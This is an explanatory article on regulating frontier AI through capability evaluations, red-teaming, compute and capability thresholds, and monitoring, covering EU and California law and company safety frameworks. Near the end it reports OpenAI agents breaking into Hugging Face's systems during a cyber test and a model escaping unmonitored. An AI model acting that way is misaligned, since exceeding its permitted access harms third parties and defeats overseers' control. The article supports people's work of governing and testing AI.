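# Capability evaluations, red-teaming and threshold monitoring as tools for regulating frontier AI models

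## What a model-level control is

A model-level control is a rule or practice that applies to a particular AI model. Examples include a law that requires a company to test a model for hacking ability before release, and a company's own promise to hold back a model that does alarmingly well on the test. The models concerned are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Anyone with access to such a model can use it to write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate other programs. The usual tools are capability evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do at its best), red-teaming (a deliberate search for ways to make a model or its safeguards fail), thresholds that trigger duties, and monitoring for later change. Most of these began as voluntary practices, and legislators have since written some of them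 into law.

### Model, system, developer and use

People use "ChatGPT" to mean the product, the model that produces its answers and sometimes the company behind both. A regulator has to be more precise, because a duty must apply to a specific party and a specific thing. The documents regulators work from are often little help. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the definitions ambiguous and inconsistent, especially on the boundary between a model and a system.

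Their own proposal for present-day neural networks defines a model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) and its architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. The standing instructions that a company places before every conversation therefore belong to the system, as does a database from which the product fetches documents. Further training changes the model because it changes the parameters, whereas giving the chatbot a new web browser changes only the system. The same definitions cover AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The European Commission explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has an interface.

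Two cases that Sun and colleagues discuss show why it matters whether a control applies to a model or to the product built on it. In China, a court convicted the developers of a chat application called AlienChat for producing obscene material. It attributed the fault to them rather than to the underlying model because components they had added to the system had elicited the material. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, and lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. The disclosures changed the product, but the personal data may well have remained embedded in the model.

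The developer is the company that trains the model. The EU's AI Act, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls it the provider, a term that also covers a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. One company can hold all these roles at once. The use is what someone does with the system, such as sorting job applications or looking for flaws in a bank's software. Much AI regulation is based on the use, with stricter rules for sensitive settings.

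### Where the approach came from

Two 2023 papers, by overlapping groups of researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, supplied much of the vocabulary. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) noted that developers already tested models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, but that very few tests covered extreme risks, meaning damage on the order of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars. It proposed such tests and tied the results to decisions about training, release, security and reporting. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) described what government would need: a process for writing safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials can see what companies are building, and some means of enforcement, up to and including licences.

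In October 2023, the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) listed nine processes that companies might adopt, but mandated none of them. It was background for the summit the UK hosted the following month. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed voluntary commitments, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy stating at what point the risk from a model would become intolerable and how the company would respond. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed only to work on shared thresholds.

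These texts define frontier models slightly differently. The Seoul signatories include any general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. Shevlane and colleagues also require that the model differ from earlier ones in scale, design or mix of abilities, since researchers understand a novel model less well. Anderljung and colleagues include models that *could* have capabilities sufficient for severe harm, because many of the precautions they propose have to begin before anyone knows whether a model has such capabilities. They conceded that their definition was too loose for a regulation. Definitions based on relative capability have a different problem, since a model stops qualifying when competitors overtake it, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

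### The case for acting on the model

The same model can be used in many settings. Its developer can build it into a chatbot, sell other companies access through an API (a connection that lets their software send requests to the model), or publish the weights for anyone to download. A rule for hospitals covers the model only in hospitals. Anderljung and colleagues think sector rules are valuable but expect them to miss some of the gravest risks, because the people most likely to do deliberate harm, such as criminals or hostile governments, are hard to identify in advance and harder to regulate than a hospital. Shevlane and colleagues add that a sufficiently dangerous model poses a risk even in a setting that looks harmless.

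There is also a case for checking a model while its developer has the only copy, because nobody can recall weights once they are in circulation. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, against the terms of the release. The UK government has noted that whoever holds a model's weights may be able to strip out the safeguards and add new abilities. Theft can put weights in circulation before the developer has released anything. Training a frontier model is expensive and running one is far cheaper, so many more people could misuse a leaked or stolen model than could build one.

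The main weakness of model-level controls is that harm never depends on the model's parameters alone. A model with a search engine and the means to run code can do things that the same model cannot do without them. Users matter as much, because a model that can write advertising copy can also write propaganda, and the developer does not see during training how it will be used. People keep finding new ways to get more out of a finished model. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps considerably improved its performance, which is a problem for any regime that relies on testing before release. Much also depends on the developer's internal practices, such as how well it guards the weights and what it lets staff do with an unreleased model. Some proposals therefore regulate the developer as well as, or instead of, its models.

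Shevlane and colleagues called model evaluation "necessary but *not sufficient*". They left aside risks that depend mostly on how AI interacts with the economy and politics, since testing a single model reveals little about them. Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow models from their proposed frontier regulation, including a drug-discovery program that researchers had repurposed to find toxic molecules. They thought more targeted laws would suit such models better, so a frontier rule can miss a dangerous model because it is specialised.

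Nearly every measure that blocks a harmful use of a general-purpose model also hinders some good use, and restrictions on publishing weights make work harder for outside researchers, including those who study safety.

### The chain of controls

The controls form a chain in which each step's result feeds the next, though developers repeat some steps and run others in parallel. No single step is reliable enough to use alone. The International AI Safety Report 2026 recommends layering several approaches, according to IISD's summary, *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*.

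A scope threshold comes first and determines whether a rule covers a model or developer at all. It relies on a fact that officials can establish early, most often training compute, which is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, grants that capability would be the more direct criterion. However, people often discover what a model can do only after its training or release, when it may be too late to start applying the rule.

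Once a rule covers a model, someone has to measure what the model can do. In a capability evaluation, evaluators give the model a set of tasks and put considerable work into elicitation, which means drawing out its best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. The result is a score or an expert's judgement. The UK government recommends that outside evaluators also get a version without safety measures, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it, and a thief or an ingenious user may remove the refusal. Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers start early, testing weaker predecessors before a training run and the new model at intervals during it.

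"Model evaluation for extreme risks" also distinguishes what a model *can* do from what it *tends* to do. It recommends separate tests for tendencies, which it expected to be harder to build. A model that behaves well in a hundred staged situations may behave differently in a real one. The paper's rule of thumb is therefore based on capability, and treats a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends unprompted.

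A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards, or a halt, become due. Evaluation results and other evidence, such as expert forecasts, determine which obligations apply. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, looked for the same few components in each company's framework: capability thresholds, security for the weights, measures against misuse of a released model, and conditions for stopping a release. The UK government wanted thresholds specific enough for different observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also suggested setting a lower buffer threshold, so that a developer acts before reaching the level of serious concern.

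The safeguards then need their own test. Safeguards prevent or limit harm from a capability that the model has, and include refusals, output filters and limits on who may use the model. Red-teamers attack the model with its safeguards in place, as an adversary would, and record which defences failed and how much effort that took. At this stage, a model-level control already examines a system, because a released product combines the model with filters, smaller models and plug-ins. Red-teamers therefore need access to more than the model, and the UK government warned that a red team cannot find all the flaws in defences it can only partly test.

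The evaluation results, the red team's record and an estimate of the remaining risk inform the decision about release. The options range from no release to unrestricted release, and include limiting access to staff or a few vetted customers, offering an API, and publishing the weights. The UK government advised trying small or reversible forms of release before large or irreversible ones. Under a voluntary framework, the developer decides. Belfield describes a stricter arrangement, "release gate" regulation, in which a regulator would rule on potentially high-risk models based on independent tests and could demand more testing or better safeguards first.

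Monitoring means reviewing records of use, incident reports and news of updates or new tools, then deciding whether to leave things as they are, evaluate the model again, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. A model whose weights have been published cannot be withdrawn.

Finally, an outsider checks the work, so that the judgement does not rest on the developer's word. The outsider needs access to the model and to the developer's records. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish outside researchers, who may explore whatever they find interesting, from auditors, who judge whether a release is safe. Access ranges from a few weeks with an API to an embedded assessment, in which the assessors have employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. The UK government thought outside evaluation particularly important before release, when its findings can still change the release decision.

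Kestrel is an invented model, and all the figures in this example are illustrative. Its developer trains it with more compute than the threshold at which the national law applies. Testers set 40 exercises in breaking into simulated company networks for a version of the model that never refuses, and it completes 22. The developer's framework has two capability thresholds. At 20 completed exercises, it requires output filters, identity checks on customers and tighter security for the weights; at 28, it rules out general release. A red team defeats the filters in six hours; after repairs, a second team needs nine days. The developer opens Kestrel to the public through an API without releasing the weights. Four months later, monitoring shows that customers have connected it to a new scanning tool. The testers repeat the exercises with that tool, Kestrel completes 31, and the developer withdraws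 general access. An outside evaluator reviewing the records then notices that the first testers had stopped every attempt after an hour. She reruns the original exercises without the new tool and with a ten-hour limit, and Kestrel completes 29.

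## Which models a rule covers

Rules usually set their scope by training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts because a large run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips that the company has to plan and pay for in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask providers to estimate the total before the main run begins. A provider that expects to exceed the threshold for the strictest duties has two weeks to notify the Commission.

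Training cost also rises with compute, so a compute threshold keeps small developers out of scope. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that renting the chips for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26. These figures assume an optimistic rental rate and exclude staff and earlier experiments.

### Counting the operations

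For the neural networks behind today's language models, a short formula gives a good approximation:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training. For each token, an active parameter is used in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameters. N counts only active parameters because some models use only part of the network for each token. The Commission gives the same formula with total parameters because it is describing "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

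A model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens has a training compute of 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the threshold of 10^26 in US state laws such as California's. Meta's Llama 3 405B is about this size, and the Austrian regulator RTR puts its training compute at roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

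A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved (utilisation). In one of its examples, the Commission assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for an Nvidia H100 chip and 50% utilisation. At that rate, the run above would take 10,000 chips about twelve weeks.

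### What the laws count

The EU uses two thresholds for training compute. In its guidelines, the Commission treats the lower one, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, with exceptions for narrow models such as one that only transcribes speech. Above the higher threshold, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

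President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the figure of 10^26. California's legislature used it in two bills. The governor vetoed the first, SB 1047 (described in a California Assembly analysis), in 2024. The second, SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), became law in September 2025.

| Rule | Line | Treatment of fine-tuning |
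|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | The provider counts all computation that directly updates the parameters. Another company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original compute. |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | The provider also counts other work that adds capability, such as generating private training data. The one-third rule applies to other companies. |
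| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; further duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | The developer adds its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | A separate line of 3 × 10^25 operations applied to fine-tuning a covered model. |

If another company fine-tunes the model in the worked example, it becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model in the EU once the fine-tuning uses more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing power was used to train the original model, the limit drops to a third of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach these levels. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use, so the law apparently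 wouldn't cover this company unless its own work passed 10^26 FLOP.

Heim and Koessler advised legislators to leave fine-tuning out of the compute count because it usually took about 1% as much compute as the main training run, and downstream companies fine-tune so often that re-measuring compute each time would be a heavy burden. That share has since grown. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports industry observers' estimates that training after the main run now takes 10 to 20% of total training compute, and many expect the proportion to rise.

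### Where the proxy fails

More compute generally lowers a model's loss, which is its error in predicting data. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, which tends to bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, accept that each of these relationships is imprecise. An ability can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, and the risk from a given ability depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

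OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, cast doubt on the first link. OpenAI trained it to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. o1 did much better than other frontier models at mathematics and coding, and it improved further when given more computing time per question. Training-compute thresholds don't count that time, because the model uses it after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the smaller o1-mini, which could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

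Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of training runs, found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, despite being newer and more capable. A threshold set just above GPT-5's training compute could therefore have covered the older model and missed its successor. According to Caputo (2025), while progress came from larger initial training runs, officials could follow which companies were gathering the resources and roughly predict what the next model would be able to do. Both tasks become harder as companies find other ways to improve their models.

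Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, creates another gap. Suppose the model in the worked example generates 10^12 tokens of text for a model with 3 × 10^10 parameters, which trains on 10^13 tokens in all. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating the text takes about 8 × 10^23. Under the Commission's guidelines, both count towards the small model's total if the text stays private, but the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the large model does not. The total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold, for a model that may have gained much of the larger one's ability. A company that distils its own model may still have to treat the two as one, because the guidelines define "model" broadly and include a provider's later development work. That reading would not cover a company that distils a rival's model.

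Algorithms improve each year and need less compute to achieve the same result, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold over time. But chips are also getting cheaper, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so smaller firms will become able to afford training runs that only the largest companies could afford before, and would then have to comply with the rule. They conclude that it is not obvious whether a threshold should go up or down, and that regulators will have to revisit it.

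### How many models cross, and who can check

*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, published by The Stack, reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP when the Commission's guidelines came out, and another 126 that might be above it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. That threshold dates from 2023, the year GPT-4 was released, and Belfield estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. He thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP was possible by 2030, which would be 20,000 times the EU's higher threshold and 2,000 times California's.

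The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical change makes that necessary (ai-act-law.eu). An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. In the meantime, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model does not match the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The Commission expects that standard to rise as capabilities do, so the provider of a model just over 10^25 should have a better case each year. But the provider has to make the case, and its duties continue while the Commission considers it.

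Outsiders disagree about whether any model has crossed the 10^26 threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current model has, and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Epoch AI's estimates put some models above it. The "several orders of magnitude" claim is hard to reconcile even with Llama 3 405B, an openly released model from 2024 that is within a factor of three of the threshold by the Austrian figure. Brookings also counts five to eight companies under the law. This is possible even if no finished model exceeds the threshold, because SB 53 covers developers that have begun training a model that would.

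The disagreement persists because companies rarely publish how much compute they used for closed models. Heim and Koessler suggest that firms renting out computing power could partly help, since they can confirm how much a customer used without seeing its data or its model's design. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. These methods can show that a company used many chips, but they are much weaker at showing what the chips were doing, which determines how much of the compute legally counts.

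In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan listed several awkward cases for counting compute, such as synthetic data and failed runs. The Commission's guidelines, published eleven days later, settled some of them for the EU. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Safety tests do not count, and neither do failed synthetic-data experiments if the developer discards the results. A checker therefore needs the developer's own records of what each job was for. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some common exclusions, including discarded branches of development, would let developers leave substantial parts of their compute out of the count.

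The Commission also accepts estimates from any method that the provider believes accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 for a model that used 1.04 × 10^25 and belongs above the threshold. This margin hardly matters for a model several times over the threshold, but near the threshold an outsider has little chance of proving a developer wrong. Under SB 53, a yearly state review of the law's definitions must consider, from 2027, whether someone other than the developer can verify who is covered, but the reviewing department can only recommend changes.

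### Other ways to draw the line

Revenue is easier to check because outsiders already audit companies' accounts. SB 53 uses it as a second test. Any developer above the compute threshold must publish basic information about a new frontier model and report serious incidents. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. An earlier version of the bill set the figure at $100 million, according to the California Assembly. However, a laboratory funded by investors could build a frontier model before it earned much revenue.

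A threshold based on research spending would cover that laboratory. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the figure is only illustrative. This kind of threshold exempts small companies, and officials would not have to reconstruct training runs to apply it. It still needs a definition of the research that counts, and theirs depends on whether the developer aims to build models with reasoning comparable to typical human cognition. Companies would dispute that phrase as much as they would dispute the treatment of synthetic data, and the law would not cover a developer that reached the frontier while spending less than the threshold.

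Benchmark scores are closer than training compute to what regulators care about. The AI Act allows the Commission to add benchmarks to its criteria, and a classified US benchmark for "covered frontier models" takes a similar approach. But developers can't get a score until there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler note that a developer might lower a model's score on a benchmark without making it much less useful, whereas cutting training compute generally makes the model less capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear a worse incentive if dangerous properties trigger the rules, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

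Official designation lets a regulator name a model that the formula misses, as the Commission may do under the AI Act for a model below 10^25 FLOP. This works well for the exceptional small model, but it would be a poor way to find most models, since officials must first learn that a model exists and gather enough evidence to justify the decision. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models that never reach the public.

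### Compute as a filter, or the company as the target

Sara Hooker (2024) was an early critic of compute thresholds. In Heim and Koessler's account, she questions whether training compute is a sound proxy for risk and warns that the thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They reply that she misjudges what a threshold is for. They would use compute only as a first filter to decide which models need a closer look. Evaluations would then determine which safeguards a model needs, and a developer could drop any precaution that proved unnecessary. EU law already uses a similar filter for online platforms. A service with at least 45 million monthly users must assess its systemic risks, although reaching that number does not in itself make a service dangerous. On this view, a filter can be crude if it is easy to apply, works before training and removes the great majority of harmless models.

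Using compute as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds cover too many models, since the developer of a harmless model only has to submit a notification and run some tests. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that they miss some models, because a model below the threshold never gets the evaluation that would have revealed its risks. Heim and Koessler suggest adding other measures, such as the number of users, as compute becomes less informative. They expected that to happen gradually, and o1 was released later the same year.

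Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover the company rather than individual models. They compare AI development with banking, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, and contrast it with drug-making, where a pill already shipped seldom becomes riskier because of something the manufacturer does. In several of their examples no single model is dangerous, so every model could pass if a rule required assessing each one separately. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or run hundreds of small models together as one system. It might also have a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with that knowledge, which would be dangerous in combination.

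In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that auditors should examine the whole organisation, because a sound test of one component can lead to a false conclusion about the company's overall risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many contributors, so this is not independent support. The paper also leaves open how a law should identify the companies it covers. It treats a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, so someone would have to measure performance to apply the definition. A 2026 proposal in Lawfare for an industry body with binding rules would cover "all frontier AI developers", so it needs a definition too. Such a body is under consideration in the US executive branch.

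The two camps are closer than their labels suggest, because the test for who is covered need not match the duties that follow. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for a law that is triggered by a model's properties but regulates the whole company. SB 53 partly follows this approach. It uses compute and revenue to decide who is covered, and it requires the safety framework to address internal governance and the security of unreleased weights as well as tests of models. But the framework has to apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a small reasoning model from the same company can fall outside it however capable it is. The evidence from o1-mini and o3-mini makes that the more serious flaw. A legislature could fix it and keep the compute filter by using compute or spending to identify the company, then requiring at least a brief capability check of every general-purpose model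 it builds.

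## Capability thresholds and what they trigger

Once a rule covers a model, the developer's duties can depend on capability thresholds. Companies set these thresholds in advance so that they decide how to respond before they have a finished model and a launch date to protect. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists such thresholds in nine of the twelve safety frameworks companies had published by December 2025.

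### Building a threshold

Google DeepMind sets a threshold by tracing the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifying the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. OpenAI does much the same and calls the analysis a threat model. The analysis has five steps, shown below in an invented example with illustrative figures.

The developer first chooses a harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the route to such a harm is plausible and measurable, nobody could have caused the harm with the tools of about 2021, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it decided persuasion did not fit these criteria. In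 the example, the harm is a criminal attack that stops payments at dozens of banks for weeks and costs $200 billion.

The second step is to describe the route. The gang finds a flaw, unknown to the vendor, in software that all the banks run. It turns the flaw into a working attack, enters the banks' networks and disables the payment systems before anyone can respond. The third step is to find the point where a model would help most. Suppose criminals can already manage most of this route, but the bottleneck is finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in well-defended software, which only a few experts can do and which takes them months.

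The fourth step is to state the ability that would remove the bottleneck, which is finding and exploiting such a flaw without expert guidance. Nobody can test that on real banks, so the fifth step is to choose a measurable indicator. Testers collect 30 flaws that vendors fixed after the model's training data ended, give the model the unfixed software and count how many flaws it finds and exploits. The developer sets the threshold at 12 and starts preparing safeguards at 8.

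Each step can go wrong. Somebody has already found the 30 flaws, so they may be easier than those that remain. The gang might also take a different route, such as attacking hundreds of small suppliers through well-known flaws, and a model that scores 5 could help greatly with that.

OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", but an internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence, not just the scores, and may ask for deeper study. That is sensible when a test is this indirect, but it means that an outsider who knows the score cannot predict the company's decision.

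### Risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a proxy for how much harm people are prepared to risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses the alternative of stating that limit directly as a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Under US aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

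In its simplest form, risk is probability multiplied by severity. For a model that helps attackers, the added risk might be:

added expected damage per year = attempts per year × increase in the chance of success × damage per success

If there are five attempts a year, a model raises each one's chance of success by 2 percentage points, and each success causes $20 billion in damage, the expected added damage is 5 × 0.02 × $20 billion = $2 billion a year. These figures are illustrative, and the increase in the chance of success is the hard one to estimate. If one team of experts puts it at 0.2 points and another at 10, the expected added damage is $200 million a year by the first estimate and $10 billion by the second. A regulator with a limit of $1 billion would approve the model on the first estimate and forbid it on the second.

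AI regulators have very little data comparable to the records of flights and component failures that aviation regulators use. OpenAI's criteria include harms that nobody could have caused before frontier AI, and these have no past frequency. The chance that an attack succeeds also depends on what attackers choose to do, and a general-purpose model opens many routes to harm. Koessler and colleagues add that a risk threshold may tempt a company to produce artificially low risk estimates.

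They still want companies to define risk thresholds, because a capability threshold without one rests on an unstated judgement about how much risk is acceptable. They advise using the risk threshold to help set the capability threshold, then relying mainly on the capability threshold when making decisions. In the bank example, the developer would have to explain why 12 exploits, rather than 6 or 20, corresponds to a risk that society would refuse, and few developers can do that at present.

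### What the main frameworks require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, so these are the easiest to compare. The table takes its wording of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy shown in the table, and its current thresholds for these weapons are called CB-1 and CB-2.

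| Threshold | What the model can do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat | Tighter security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
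| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (to February 2026) | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a weapon and use it | The safeguards that the policy requires for this threshold |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 (to February 2026) | Substantially help a moderately resourced state programme | A further set of required safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Mitigations |

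OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds by who gets help from a model and with what. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, so it is partly a risk threshold and brings back the problem of estimating probabilities. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it starts applying mitigations before a model reaches one of these levels and that it explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added another tier, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains.

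Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares the model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. If they compared each model with its predecessor instead, small increases in danger could add up to a large one without any single model crossing the threshold.

OpenAI also has thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months. The second test is unusually easy to measure, but OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. A developer relying on it would start the required halt only after several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed.

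### What happened when models reached them

OpenAI's first threshold decisions were precautions. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it described the extra safeguards and tests it was preparing. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. The framework allows this, since OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross. Treating a model as High when it isn't inconveniences the developer and annoys some customers, but failing to treat a model as High when it is could be far worse.

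Caution is more disruptive at the Critical threshold, where the prescribed response is a halt. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model later released as GPT-6 Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on evaluations that were only days old. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

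On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one type of training for the company's latest models and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued, and OpenAI restarted the large one on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical and said that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra was the first model to receive this designation, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

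The evidence for the designation shows how an indicator can stop being informative near the threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning the model might have seen some of the answers in training, and built a new version from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", far more than the published examples cover, so OpenAI had to extrapolate and erred on the side of caution.

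Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Having two thresholds lets a developer strengthen its safeguards at the first without having to treat the model as if it had reached the second. This depends on testers being able to distinguish help with a known weapon from help with a new one, though both involve much of the same laboratory work.

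### Did the Critical threshold bind OpenAI?

In the framework in force when Astra arrived, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but the update seems to have come too late. On 18 August OpenAI still described the revision as future work. Four weeks after the designation, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company was working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

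The halt is harder to judge. OpenAI stopped much of the work on Astra but let some continue. It could argue that Astra was not officially Critical until 1 September, by which time the safeguards were in place. A critic could answer that a company that cannot rule out Critical should treat the model as Critical, and that *Path to Astra* describes what OpenAI did without setting a standard that the next model could fail. The wording supports either reading, and nobody outside the company had the authority to choose between them.

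The threshold changed OpenAI's behavior. OpenAI imposed new controls within a day of a finding that it could have kept private, and it initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. However, the threshold does not fully explain the delays. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI says the two-week pause followed that incident.

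The break-in also showed that a threshold offers no protection if the developer underestimates the model, or if the safeguards it triggers start only at release. No OpenAI model was rated Critical in July. At the High level, the framework required safeguards against misuse for external release and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour for large-scale internal use, but the harm happened during a test. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was running the monitoring on the model that escaped, and that the company's chief scientist explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

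OpenAI has since tied more of its checks to stages of development. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also confirmed that the company was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until the model met OpenAI's safety standards.

### Vague wording and the power to revise

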